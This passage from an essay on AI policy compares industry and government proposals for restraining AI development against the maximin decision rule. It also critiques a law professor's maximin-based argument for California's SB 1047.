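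In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down by a year or two. He gives weight to the people who would die waiting for cures, and he thinks developers can use the time to make catastrophe less likely. Both considerations are irrelevant under maximin. Under Bostrom's assumptions, if the risk of catastrophe is 10% and 0.8% of people die each year, a two-year delay raises the life expectancy of people alive now only if it brings the risk below about 8.7%. That seems achievable if safety research makes any real progress. Anthropic's own delay in November, of at least six weeks, was much shorter.

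### The place of maximin in these decisions

The table compares the proposals, laws and decisions on the five questions.

| | What triggers restraint | Who must prove what | What people must stop or limit | What ends the restraint | How delay counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | The prospect of superintelligence | Its developers must convince scientists and the public | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Many signatories expect narrow AI to supply the benefits |
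| Draft treaty | A risk of extinction of around 10% | Developers need approval for larger training runs | Large training runs and some research | Tested alignment methods and other safeguards | As a cost, but without an estimate |
| Precaution as a legal duty | A plausible threat of serious or irreversible harm | Disputed | Each government decides | Better evidence | Governments look for cost-effective measures |
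| EU duties for large models | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or similar abilities | Developers must assess and reduce risks | Releasing models with unacceptable risks | Adequate safeguards | Mainly through lighter duties for lower risks |
| US cost-benefit guidance | Benefits of a rule that justify its costs | The agency must justify the rule | Whatever the rule covers | A change in the rule | As a cost, in money where possible |
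| Anthropic's revised pledge | Inadequate safeguards and a significant lead | The company judges itself | Its own development | Adequate safeguards, or the loss of its lead | Through the danger of falling behind |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | A critical cyber ability that the company can't rule out | The company must rule it out or add controls | Work without stricter controls | Stricter controls | No published estimate |
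| Amodei's call to slow down | Abilities that grow faster than safety work | Developers must show progress on safety | The pace of development | The end of a year or two | As lives that earlier cures would have saved |

None of these applies maximin. The Statement comes closest, because it gives no probability of disaster and would restrain development until others are convinced. But it would allow development after a broad consensus, which would still leave some possibility of disaster.

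The law professor Matthew Tokson appealed to maximin by name in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argued that when a new technology carries a real but uncertain risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He used this argument to support SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for critical harms and take reasonable care to prevent those harms. The governor vetoed the bill 13 days after the article appeared.

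Maximin doesn't support that bill, because the worst outcome would be extinction with or without it. Tokson's argument that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe compares probabilities rather than worst outcomes.

Tokson also believes that people can estimate those probabilities. He suggests multiplying the chance that someone builds AI more capable than humans, the chance that its goals conflict with ours, and the chance that it then wipes us out. For example, chances of 50%, 40% and 50% would give 10%. Each figure is a guess based on loose comparisons, such as the extinctions that humans have caused among other species, so a range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is designed for such a range. It would support a bill like SB 1047 for the reason Tokson gives, if the bill's tests lowered the highest credible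 risk enough to justify their cost.
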